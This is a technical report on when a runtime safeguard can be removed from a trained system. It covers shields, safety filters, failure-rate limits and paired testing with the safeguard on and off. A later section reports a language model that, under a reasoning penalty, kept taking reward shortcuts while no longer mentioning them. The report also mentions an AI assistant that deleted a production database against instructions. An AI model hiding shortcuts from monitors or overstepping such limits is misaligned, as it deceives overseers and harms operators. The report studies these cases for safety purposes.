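# How Much Evidence Is Needed Before Removing a Runtime Safeguard from a Trained System

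## What a runtime safeguard does and what changes when it is removed

A runtime safeguard is any mechanism or person that watches a system in operation and can block, correct or stop its actions. Engineers often train a machine with a safeguard switched on and then want to run it without one. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, studied teams of robots that cross a shared arena to reach individual goals while avoiding obstacles and each other. During training, a filter checks all the robots' proposed movements twenty times a second and corrects any that would lead to a collision. The researchers then ran a policy (the learned rule by which a robot chooses its movements), which a standard method had trained under the filter, in simulation with the filter off. All the robots still reached their goals, but they collided in 98% of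 the test episodes. A filter that prevents collisions during training also keeps them out of the training record, so no one could have learned of this danger from that record.

A policy is usually a neural network that takes in what the robot senses and outputs a movement command. Most policies in this literature come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each time step the system observes its surroundings and acts, the surroundings change, and the training program computes a number called the reward. For the robots, the reward rises with progress towards the goal and falls with a collision. Over many repetitions the program adjusts the policy to raise the sum of future rewards, usually giving later rewards less weight. The system may try anything during training. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the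 Training and Performance*, give the example of an industrial arm learning to place objects, which could damage itself or the factory, or injure a nearby worker. Most training therefore happens in simulation, and a safeguard makes the risk of training on real hardware tolerable.

A failure is an outcome that the people responsible have decided in advance must not happen, such as a collision or a harmful prescription. The failure rate is the probability of a failure per trial, per hour or per mile. It is hard to interpret without the operating conditions, which are the situations the system meets in use and how often each occurs. In the robot experiments, one policy collided in 8% of episodes with three robots and four obstacles, and in every episode with sixteen robots and two obstacles.

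### The loop of proposal, check and action

With a safeguard in place, the policy proposes an action at each time step and the safeguard checks it. The system then takes the action that results from the check, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gave one of the earliest rigorous descriptions of this loop. In the paper, the safeguard is called a shield. It must never let the system violate a written safety rule, and it may block an action only if that action could lead to a violation.

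To build a shield, the designer writes the safety rule in a formal language and adds a coarse model of the environment that allows for everything the environment might do. An algorithm combines the two into a game in which the environment determines what happens next, the system selects an action, and the system wins if it never enters an unsafe state. The algorithm finds every state from which the system can win whatever the environment does, and the shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to one of those states.

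Their example of a water tank shows why this takes planning ahead. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither fill up nor run dry. An open valve lets in one to two litres a second, the outflow is between zero and one, and the valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. A monitor that reacted only at 100 litres would be too late. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because from 94 litres three seconds of full inflow and no outflow would bring the level to 100. This calculation depends on the model of the tank but not on how the policy works inside. If the real inflow could reach three litres a second, the limit of 93 would be too high and the guarantee would no longer hold.

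### Kinds of safeguard

Alshiekh and colleagues describe a shield that can be placed before or after the policy. A shield placed before the policy works as an action mask, which removes the unsafe actions so that the policy chooses among the rest. If the policy assigns a probability to each action, the mask sets the probabilities of the unsafe actions to zero and scales up the others to sum to one. A shield placed after the policy replaces the policy's chosen action only if that action is unsafe.

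For actions on a continuous scale, such as a speed or a steering angle, the obvious replacement for an unsafe proposal is the nearest safe one. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this action projection. The robots' filter is an instance. In the simpler version of the experiment, where each robot sets its own velocity directly, the filter solves

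$$u^{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - u^{\text{raw}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}_c + \alpha h_c \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } c.$$

Here $u^{\text{raw}}$ lists the movements that all the robots propose, and each $c$ is a pair of things that must not touch. The gap $h_c$ is the distance between them minus their sizes and a safety margin, and the designer sets the constant $\alpha$. The condition lets a gap close no faster than $\alpha$ times its current size, so robots can approach each other freely when far apart but not at all once they reach the margin. The number of robot pairs grows from three with three robots to 190 with twenty, and obstacles and walls add more pairs.

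A blunter remedy is to switch to a backup controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the one that F-16 fighter aircraft use to avoid hitting the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The backup always uses this same manoeuvre, which engineers could verify beforehand and pilots knew from their training.

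The student's instructor was also watching from another aircraft and radioed three times for a recovery, but the student was unconscious and could not perform one. A person who can only warn does not meet the definition of a safeguard, whereas a safety driver in a robotaxi meets it because they can take the wheel.

A language model's actions are words, and its safeguard is usually a classifier, a second model that checks for dangerous content and can stop an answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a two-stage system in *next generation constitutional classifiers*. A probe that needs very little compute reads the model's internal activations on all traffic and passes any suspicious exchange to a more powerful classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the accompanying paper, reports that evaluating an answer together with the conversation around it fixes weaknesses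 that classifiers had when they evaluated the answer alone.

A safety filter replaces an unsafe proposed action with a safe one before the system carries it out. Most of the automatic designs share the parts that *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) identifies in such a filter: a monitor that judges the proposal, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a rule for when to override. Any of these parts can fail. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a filter needs fresh estimates of the system's state, with justified bounds on their error, and a corrective action that is physically available. If a sensor reading is out of date, the filter may well approve an action that causes a collision.

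### What removal changes

Safeguards can be used in training, in operation, or in both. The F-16 system is used only in operation, because a human pilot flies the plane rather than a trained policy. Alshiekh and colleagues note that a shield that checks the actions a policy chooses can also be added after the policy has finished learning. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) deliberately keeps the same filter in both phases, so that its robot policies learn to cooperate with the filter and pick tactics that avoid needless overrides. Gadipudi and colleagues use their safeguard only in training. This report concerns removal after training, whether operators remove the safeguard on the first day of use or after a period of supervised use.

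A long clean record with a runtime safeguard in place is evidence about the policy and the safeguard together, so it doesn't establish that the policy is safe alone. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) guarantees safety only as long as the shield is in use. Hobbs and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from control theory, where safety is a property of the closed loop, meaning the machine and whatever controls it. Removing the safeguard creates a different loop, which has no record of its own.

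A policy trained with a shield may still propose unsafe actions when training ends. Suppose the policy proposes an unsafe action and the shield carries out a safe one instead. The training program has to assign the proposal a reward. If it assigns the reward that the safe action earned, the policy isn't penalized for unsafe proposals, and the best policy can include them. If it imposes a penalty, training pushes the policy away from such proposals but may not eliminate them. Alshiekh and colleagues concluded that in either case, this type of shield has to stay on after training.

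*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes mathematically how a safeguard affects training. Let $P(s' \mid s, a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and let $\eta(s,a)$ be the safeguard's corrected action. A policy trained behind the safeguard only experiences $P(s' \mid s, \eta(s,a))$. Many different unsafe proposals lead to the same corrected action and therefore the same result, so the learning algorithm has little basis for telling a slightly unsafe proposal from a disastrous one. After the safeguard is removed, outcomes follow $P(s' \mid s, a)$, and the policy has no experience of what its uncorrected actions do in the states where the safeguard used to step in.

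A log of the safeguard's interventions recovers some of the missing information. Krasowski and colleagues note that a safeguard that blocks every unsafe action may also block some safe ones, so a count of interventions can overstate the danger. The count can also understate the danger, because each correction prevents whatever would have followed. Gadipudi and colleagues found that the near-collision states an unfiltered policy may reach are missing from filtered training data. A policy that needed one correction per hour might, without the safeguard, reach a situation where it makes repeated bad choices. One cannot tell from the log whether this would happen, which is why Hamilton and colleagues evaluated every agent in their study both with and without its safeguard.

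### Reasons for removing a safeguard and for keeping it

The most obvious reason to remove a safeguard is the computing time it takes. With twenty robots, the joint filter takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available, and it first has to gather every robot's position and intended movement. The policy alone takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot and needs no communication. Aircraft and spacecraft have even less computing power to spare, because their computers must meet limits on size, weight and power and withstand vibration and radiation. However, safeguards can become more efficient. Anthropic's earlier classifiers added 23.7% to the computation required, and the newer ones add about 1%. Where a more efficient safeguard is feasible, removal should be compared with switching to it as well as with keeping the current one.

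Lost performance is a weaker reason to remove a safeguard than it seems. Although a cautious filter rules out some good actions, simulated cars trained under filters in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) ended with the same reward as the comparison methods or, in some cases, more. The shielded agents of Alshiekh and colleagues also did at least as well as the unshielded ones. Cao and colleagues object that abrupt corrections disturb learning, but removing the safeguard after training does not undo that disturbance. In the experiments with three robots and four obstacles, the policies that reached nearly all their goals without a filter were also the ones that collided, so some of the apparent performance loss comes from avoiding collisions.

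The main cost of human overseers is wages, such as those of a robotaxi's safety driver. Every kind of safeguard can also raise false alarms. Anthropic's earlier classifiers raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. False alarms are more serious in a cockpit, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch off the F-16's collision-avoidance system. Its developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and gave the pilot an off switch. They also had to make sure that a failed navigation unit could not cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Removing a safeguard takes away its protection, but also the failures it could cause.

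The case for keeping a runtime safeguard is that it can catch the policy's mistakes. With a working safeguard, a failure requires the policy to propose something dangerous and the safeguard to miss it on the same occasion, whereas without one the policy's mistake is enough. Hobbs and colleagues add that a safeguard is generally simpler to verify than the policy it watches, and that engineers need not verify it again each time the policy changes. Once the safeguard is removed, every update to the policy reopens the question of whether it can run alone. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that a safeguard should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

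### What an upper bound at 95% confidence means

Könighofer and colleagues repeat an old caution that testing can often reveal failures but cannot show their absence. If testers run a policy without its safeguard for a long series of trials and see no failure, the true failure rate may be zero, or it may be low enough that no failure happened to occur in those trials. The testers can calculate an upper bound, a limit that the true rate probably does not exceed. For a bound at 95% confidence, this means that if many teams repeated the whole test on fresh trials and calculated the bound in the same way, at least 95% of them would get a bound at or above the true failure rate. The rest would get a bound that was too low, and they could not tell this from their own data.

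People often misread the 95% figure. It does not mean that 95% of trials are safe. It also does not mean that the true failure rate has a 95% chance of lying below the limit computed from a particular test, because calculating that probability requires an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test. Nor is a limit of one failure in a thousand trials an estimate of the policy's failure rate, since the policy may fail far less often and the test may have been too short to show it.

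The bound also applies only to the policy and operating conditions that were tested. For example, a bound from trials with three robots does not apply to a deployment of sixteen.

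## Setting the failure rate that removal must meet

An upper bound on a failure rate can justify removing a safeguard only once someone has decided how low the bound must be. This limit should be set before testing, because a team that has seen its results can usually find a standard that they meet. BMW did this for its first car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, made the acceptable level of risk part of the product's definition, before design and testing. Engineers cannot work out the limit from the machine alone, because it depends on what society will accept, as Littlewood points out in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000). Regulators usually judge this by weighing benefits against costs.

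### What removal does to the failure rate

Suppose the policy alone would fail at a rate $p$ per task. The safeguard has recall $r$, which is the share of those would-be failures that it catches. Only the failures it misses get through, so the combined rate is

$$q = p(1-r).$$

Removing the safeguard raises the failure rate from $q$ back to $p$, which multiplies failures by $p/q = 1/(1-r)$. With a recall of 0.99, a system that fails once in 100,000 tasks with its safeguard would fail once in 1,000 without it. A better safeguard therefore makes a clean record weaker evidence about the policy. According to Littlewood, the software that protects the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, must fail on at most one in 1,000 demands. That is a recall of at least 0.999, so removing the software would multiply unhandled emergencies by at least 1,000 if there were no other protection.

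The formula leaves out failures that the safeguard causes, such as a rear-end collision after needless braking. If these happen at rate $s$, the combined rate is $p(1-r)+s$ and removal adds only $pr-s$. In the examples below, $s$ is zero.

The recall in the formula has to be measured on this policy's own failures. A safeguard's score on a standard set of dangerous cases can be far off, because the policy may fail in a different mix of cases. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, measured how much this matters for a simulated car. They saved five versions of its controller during training and drove each through 2,400 scenarios without a safeguard. Then they replayed every crash with a monitor that could brake in the last two seconds. In the lightest traffic, the first version crashed 0.95 times per kilometre, and the monitor prevented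 76% of the crashes. The last version crashed 0.29 times per kilometre, but the monitor prevented only 57% of the crashes, because training had mostly eliminated the mistakes that it could fix.

With twice as many vehicles on the road, the last version crashed 26% less often than the second when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did. Anyone who assumed that the monitor's recall had stayed the same would have underestimated the last version's accident rate, averaged over all traffic levels, by 39%. These cars were far worse than any real one, and the researchers offer their numbers only as proof that the effect can happen.

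Underestimating recall is the dangerous mistake in a removal decision. A team that knows only the combined failure rate $q$ has to infer the policy's rate $p$ from the recall $r$, using $p = q/(1-r)$. If the team assumes a recall of 0.9 and the true value is 0.99, it will expect removal to multiply failures by 10 instead of 100. This mistake is more likely with a good policy, which produces few failures on which to measure recall. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives an example in which a detector catches 85 of about 200 dangerous errors in 100,000 images. The observed recall is 0.43, but the paper claims only 0.30, at 99.99% confidence. That lower limit is cautious for a team relying on the detector, but the cautious figure for a team removing it is the upper limit, about 0.55 on the same data.

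The policy and the safeguard may also miss the same cases. For example, a hypothetical policy fails in one task in 1,000 for ordinary reasons and in one in 10,000 because of glare. Its safeguard catches 99.9% of the ordinary failures but none of those caused by glare, because it uses the same camera. The combined failure rate is then about one in 10,000, roughly 90 times what a recall of 0.999 would imply. If more training removed the ordinary failures, recall would drop to zero, and removing the safeguard would add no failures. The policy would still fail in glare, though, and the team would have had much less protection than it thought. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, requires sufficient independence between a learned component and its monitor. Separate sensors help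 but do not keep recall constant. Terrosi and colleagues' monitor used laser ranging that the controller did not have, and its recall still fell.

### Absolute limits, comparisons and margins

Aviation has the best-known absolute limits. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on airliner systems, allows fewer failures as the consequences get worse:

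| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they set a limit of one in ten million for all systems together. They later assumed that systems could cause a catastrophe in at most a hundred ways and divided the limit equally among them. One in a billion is therefore the limit for a single type of failure. If it were applied to everything a policy might do wrong, it would be a hundred times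 stricter than the limit for all aircraft systems together.

An absolute limit protects people equally well however bad the previous system was, and an applicant cannot pass by choosing a weak comparison. But it ignores the alternative, so it could exclude a policy that fails once in a million hours while people who fail a hundred times as often keep doing the job. Numerical limits also depend on accompanying rules. For example, the FAA does not accept a single cause of catastrophic failure, however low its calculated probability. A policy without its safeguard might break that rule, since one wrong output could be enough to cause such a failure.

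*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) lists the failure limits for the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508. At the highest level, a function that rarely has to act may fail at most once in 10,000 uses, and one that works continuously at most once in 100 million hours. Each level down allows ten times as many failures. However, Werling and colleagues note that engineers have no broadly accepted way to validate software reliability statistically, so in practice the level determines how rigorous the development process must be, and software can meet a level without anyone having measured its failure rate.

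The second kind of standard compares the machine with whoever does the job now. UN rules adopted in June 2026 require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). BMW's framework turns this idea into an inequality,

$$k_s \,\lambda_{\text{system}} < \lambda_{\text{human}},$$

where each $\lambda$ is a rate of injuries per hour and $k_s$ is a safety factor greater than one. The system has to satisfy it separately for injuries of any kind, for severe or fatal ones, and for deaths. In Werling and colleagues' illustrative figures, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, or 1.5 severe or fatal injuries per ten million hours. With a safety factor of two, the system would have to stay below half of that.

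The argument for using the human failure rate as the standard is that people already live with it, so a machine that beats it reduces harm. The two rates must be compared under the same operating conditions. Werling and colleagues warn that restricting a car to easier roads may also lower the failure rate it is allowed, because humans crash less there. The standard has a more serious weakness for removal decisions because it leaves out the option of keeping the safeguard. Suppose humans fail once in 10,000 trips, the policy alone once in 100,000, and the policy with its safeguard once in ten million. The policy alone fails a tenth as often as humans, but removing the safeguard still multiplies failures by 100.

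Comparing the proposed system with the one running today avoids this problem. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made such a comparison when it assessed whether airliners could fly with a single pilot at the controls during cruise. It concluded that, with current cockpits, safety equivalent to that of two-pilot crews "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". Its concerns included a pilot becoming incapacitated or drowsy and the loss of cross-checks between pilots. Requiring equivalent safety put the burden of proof on those who wanted the change, so EASA could reach this conclusion without showing that single-pilot cruise is dangerous.

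No finite test can show that two rates are exactly equal, so the third standard allows the new system to be worse by a stated margin. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, so the second can catch what the first misses. In the trial, an AI system chose which mammograms needed only one reader and also helped the radiologists spot cancers. The researchers counted cancers that screening had missed and that were found before the next round or within two years. The protocol allowed up to 20% more of these than with standard double reading. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the control group 1.76, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, just inside the limit of 1.20.

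This standard measures what removal changes, and it requires the operator to state how much extra risk is acceptable. But a relative margin is very strict when nothing replaces the safeguard. Removing a safeguard with recall $r$ multiplies failures by $1/(1-r)$, so a 20% margin requires $1/(1-r) \le 1.2$, or a recall of at most one sixth. Only a rather poor safeguard could be removed, unless the policy improved or something else took over part of the work, as the AI system did in the Swedish trial. Margins can also compound. Four successive changes that each use the full 20% would roughly double the failure rate, so every comparison should use the original system as the baseline.

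A margin can instead be an absolute amount, such as one extra failure per million tasks. This makes more sense when the combined rate is already tiny, but someone still has to choose the amount.

### A limit from costs and harms

One way to choose it is to compare what the safeguard costs with the harm it prevents. Let $c$ be the cost of the safeguard per use and $H$ the harm per failure, both in money. Removal saves $c$ on every use. It also raises the failure rate from $p(1-r)$ to $p$, an increase of $pr$, which costs $prH$ per use on average. Removal is therefore worthwhile only if

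$$p\,r < \frac{c}{H}.$$

The cost should include computing, wages and the useful work that the safeguard blocks. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) calls this last loss the availability cost and measures it by comparing the system's performance with and without its monitor.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a safeguard costs $0.01 per task. If each failure does $1,000 of harm, removing the safeguard is worthwhile only if it adds fewer than 1 failure per 100,000 tasks. If each failure does $1 million of harm, the limit is 1 in 100 million. In the earlier system, where the safeguard has a recall of 0.99 and the combined failure rate is 1 in 100,000, removal would add 99 failures per 100,000 tasks, which exceeds even the higher limit. At $1,000 per failure, the operator would save 1 cent per task and cause about 99 cents of harm.

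A team that doesn't know the recall can still use the rule. The added failure rate $pr$ is never higher than $p$, the policy's own failure rate, so a policy with $p$ below $c/H$ meets the rule at any recall. The rule also gets stricter as $c$ falls. If $c$ included only the safeguard's computation, switching to Anthropic's newer classifiers would lower the acceptable added failure rate by a factor of about 24.

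Uncertainty about the harm can change the limit considerably. Suppose 99% of failures cost $1,000 and the other 1% cost $1 million. A limit based on the typical failure would be 1 in 100,000, but the average harm is $10,990, which gives a limit of about 1 in 1.1 million. Often nobody knows the share of very costly failures to within a factor of ten, which makes the limit about as uncertain. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) calculate risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity, much as the break-even rule does. But they keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because averaging can hide rare catastrophic harm, and treat any worsening in safety as a hard constraint.

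The rule also assumes that later savings can make up for a loss. This is reasonable for a wrong refund but not for a death or a failure that bankrupts the operator. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A good backup would limit the loss to the cost of repair, but without one the data may be gone for good, and later savings can't restore it.

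Removing a safeguard may be unfair to third parties, since the operator keeps the savings while a bystander may suffer the injury. Even if the total benefit exceeds the total harm, some people may bear far too much of the risk. British limits for workers in large industrial plants address this by capping each person's risk. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* gives the maximum tolerable risk of death as one in 1,000 per year and the target as one in a million. Where failures can kill people or do permanent damage, it seems best to set such a cap first and use the break-even rule only to tighten it.

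### From a single action to a year of use

A limit per hour means little to a team that measures failures per action. If each action fails with probability $a$, and the actions are independent, an episode of $n$ actions fails with probability

$$1-(1-a)^n \approx na \quad \text{when } na \text{ is small}.$$

The robots in Gadipudi and colleagues' experiments act 20 times a second, or 72,000 times an hour. To meet the strictest hourly limit in IEC 61508, one failure in 100 million hours, such a robot could fail only about once in seven trillion actions. This conversion assumes that actions fail independently, which is doubtful. A policy in a near-failure state, where one or a few wrong actions lead to failure, may well choose several wrong actions in a row, and counting each one as a failure would count the same crash several times. Counting failed episodes avoids this, provided that the test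 episodes are as long as those in real use.

Accuracy figures need even more conversion. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts the 80 to 99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for with the railway limit for the highest integrity level, which it translates as one failure in 100,000 years. At twenty decisions a second, 99% accuracy would mean an error every five seconds. Most errors do no harm, though, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Werling and colleagues bridge the gap for short-lived hazards by multiplying four quantities:

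$$\lambda_{\text{injury}} = \lambda_{\text{scenario}} \times p_{\text{behaviour}} \times p_{\text{collision}} \times p_{\text{injury}}.$$

As an invented example, suppose another car cuts in once every ten hours, and the system brakes too late in one in 10,000 of these cases. If one in ten late reactions causes a collision, and one in twenty collisions causes a severe injury, there would be one severe injury every 20 million hours on average. This scenario alone would use two thirds of the limit calculated above with a safety factor of two.

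The last step is to multiply the failure rate by the amount of use. The FAA describes a catastrophic failure that meets its standard as one not expected in the entire operational life of all aircraft of a type. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours. At the limit of one in a billion per hour, a given kind of failure has about a 9% chance of occurring in that time. If a hundred kinds of failure each occurred at that rate, the fleet would have nine catastrophes on average. The FAA states that its figures are not accident-rate goals.

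Software can accumulate use much faster. A hypothetical service that handles a million tasks a day completes 365 million a year. If removing its safeguard adds one failure in 100,000 tasks, there will be 3,650 extra failures a year. At one in 100 million, the break-even limit for a $1 million harm, there would still be 3.65 a year on average, and the chance of at least one would be $1-e^{-3.65}$, or about 97%. Those failures would cost an average of $3.65 million a year, the same amount the operator saves by removing the safeguard. If the operator instead wanted no more than a 1% chance of even one extra failure in a year, the limit would be about one in 36 billion tasks, and it would have to halve each time the volume doubled.

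## Testing the system with the safeguard switched off

A limit on the failure rate is of little use until someone measures how often the policy fails without the safeguard. Some evidence usually exists before any test, because most safeguards log their interventions. If each intervention prevented a failure, the log shows how many failures would otherwise have occurred. For example, if a safeguard steps in 30 times in 300,000 trials, each time in a different trial, this suggests that the policy alone would fail once per 10,000 trials.

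This estimate leaves out the failures that the safeguard missed. Dividing by the safeguard's recall corrects for them, so a recall of 0.9 would raise the estimate to 1.1 per 10,000. If the operator would notice every missed failure, as with a crash, they can count the misses instead of assuming a recall. Three crashes and 30 interventions make 33 attempted failures, which is also 1.1 per 10,000. The correction is much harder when the operator never hears of a miss, such as a wrong drug dose given by a chatbot.

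### Why interventions and failures differ

The estimate assumes that every intervention prevented a failure, but many safeguards intervene well before a failure is certain. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes software that calculates the risk of each action, defined as the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the system takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The paper's example shield blocks any action whose risk over 15 steps exceeds 5%. Thirty interventions by such a shield may have prevented only one or two failures, but they may also have prevented nearly 30, because a real policy won't necessarily behave as safely as possible after a risky action.

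An action mask leaves even less to count because it prevents the policy from proposing unsafe actions, so there are no interventions to log.

Hamilton and colleagues counted interventions with a filter on and safety violations with it off, so the two counts can be compared. In their main task, a simulated spacecraft tries to dock with another, and the filter enforces speed limits that get lower as it approaches. Each time step above a limit counts as a violation. The agents (trained policies) in the table below learned without a filter but received a penalty for violations. Each figure is an average over 1,000 runs.

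| Task | How the filter intervenes | Interventions per run, filter on | Violations per run, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | Switches to a backup controller | 1.04 | 1.14 |
| 2D docking | Makes the smallest sufficient correction | 135 | 1.20 |
| 3D docking | Switches to a backup controller | 0 | 0.92 |
| 3D docking | Makes the smallest sufficient correction | 62 | 1.30 |

The agents broke the limits about once per run in every row, but the number of interventions ranged from none to 135, depending mostly on the filter. The filter that makes small corrections starts early and makes many of them, so its log overstated the violations about a hundredfold in two dimensions. In three dimensions, the backup filter never acted in 1,000 runs, so it couldn't have changed what the agents did. They presumably broke the limits about as often with it on as with it off, and it missed every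 violation. Anyone who relied on its empty log would have thought that the agents obeyed the limits.

A policy may also recover without the filter's help. In another of Hamilton and colleagues' tasks, agents had to keep a pendulum upright. For one group, the filter intervened 294 times in 1,000 runs. With the filter off, the same agents kept the pendulum within its limits in all 1,000 runs.

A good simulator can correct for both false alarms and unaided recoveries. Until the safeguard first intervenes, a trial with it on is the same as a trial with it off. Engineers can therefore save the state at the first intervention in each trial, load it into the simulator, and let the policy continue alone many times. The estimated failure rate without the safeguard is then

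$$\hat{p} = \frac{m + \sum_i f_i}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of trials, $m$ is the number of failures in trials without any intervention, and $f_i$ is the share of replays from intervention $i$ that end in failure. Suppose that, in the earlier example, 20% of the replays fail on average and the three crashes happened without any intervention. The 30 interventions then count as six failures, and the total is nine in 300,000 trials, or about one in 33,000. The first estimate was more than three times as high. The method is only as good as the simulator, though, and it covers only the operating conditions in which the log was collected.

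Those conditions can matter a lot. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies that choose both an action and how long to wait before the next one. In one task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the filter overrode the policy on about 0.04% of steps under normal conditions and on 13.91% when the researchers made the system 30% lighter without retraining the policy. Their policy for a simulated drone needed no overrides even when they changed the drone's mass by 30% in either direction, but they describe this as a property of the policy under the tested conditions, not a guarantee.

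### When the policy learns to avoid the monitor

Entries in the log can also stop because the policy has learned to avoid what the monitor looks for. Google saw this happen in a language model. Such a model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and a monitor can search that text for signs of misbehaviour, such as shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning during a training run. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

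Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During it, solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably suppressed such talk in the first run.

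If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Someone reading the model's reasoning could have found about 89 of the first 100 but only 80 of the 126, so the log would have shown a 10% fall in shortcuts when the actual number had risen. Correcting for recall would have required measuring it again, because the original value of 0.89 gives an estimate of 90 shortcuts instead of 126.

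Google gives this accident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The same problem could arise with any safeguard whose interventions lower the reward, because the policy can raise its reward by behaving safely or by failing in ways the safeguard doesn't detect. A team that wants to use a log as evidence should therefore keep at least one monitor out of training and judge it against actual outcomes.

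### Running the same policy with and without its safeguard

The direct test compares the policy's performance with its safeguard on and off. Testers first stop the policy from learning further, then run it once each way from each starting state, with the same random events.

Suppose a team runs the policy twice from each of 10,000 starting states, once with the safeguard on and once with it off. The policy fails only with the safeguard off in 40 states, only with it on in five, and both times in ten. It fails 50 times alone and 15 times with the safeguard, so removal would add 35 failures per 10,000 trials. The test also measures the safeguard's recall on this policy's own failures, which is 40 out of 50, or 0.8. The safeguard causes the five failures that occur only when it is on, and these are hard to identify from a log.

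Pairing the runs makes the comparison more precise. The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the 45 starting states in which the two outcomes differ, so the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{45}$, or 6.7 failures per 10,000 trials. If each condition used separate random starting states, the standard error would be about 8.0, and testers would need 44% more trials to reach the same precision.

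The policy must also run exactly as it would after removal. Haroon and colleagues' policies receive a signal showing whether the filter acted on the previous step. Without the filter, this signal would always be off, even in dangerous states where it had usually been on. If the signal still worked during the test, the policy would get a warning that it would not have after removal.

Many papers include a comparison "without the filter" that doesn't test removing the filter from a policy trained with it. Haroon and colleagues, for example, trained new policies without their filter, and these had to act 1.27 to 1.84 times as often as the originals. This shows that the filter helped with training, but not what would happen if someone removed it from the original policies.

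### Results from spacecraft docking

Hamilton and colleagues did test the same policies with and without the filter. They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, filter, learning algorithm and training method. The ten agents in each combination differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They ran each trained agent 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it.

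In the docking task, the spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target. It succeeds if it comes within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second, and arriving any faster counts as a crash. The results below are for one learning algorithm, PPO, and for a filter that simulates a backup controller and switches to it when the agent's action would leave the backup unable to keep the spacecraft safe.

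| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2D docking | No | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 2D docking | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3D docking | No | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3D docking | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

When the researchers switched the filter off, success in 2D docking fell from 0.92 to 0.34 for agents trained without a penalty for filter interventions. This is dependence on the safeguard, a loss of safety or success that appears when a system trained with a safeguard runs without it. Training with the penalty made the drop in 2D docking smaller, but only in 3D docking did the penalized agents do as well without the filter as with it. Since the results differed between two versions of one task, a team can't assume that a training method that worked elsewhere has prevented dependence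 in its own system.

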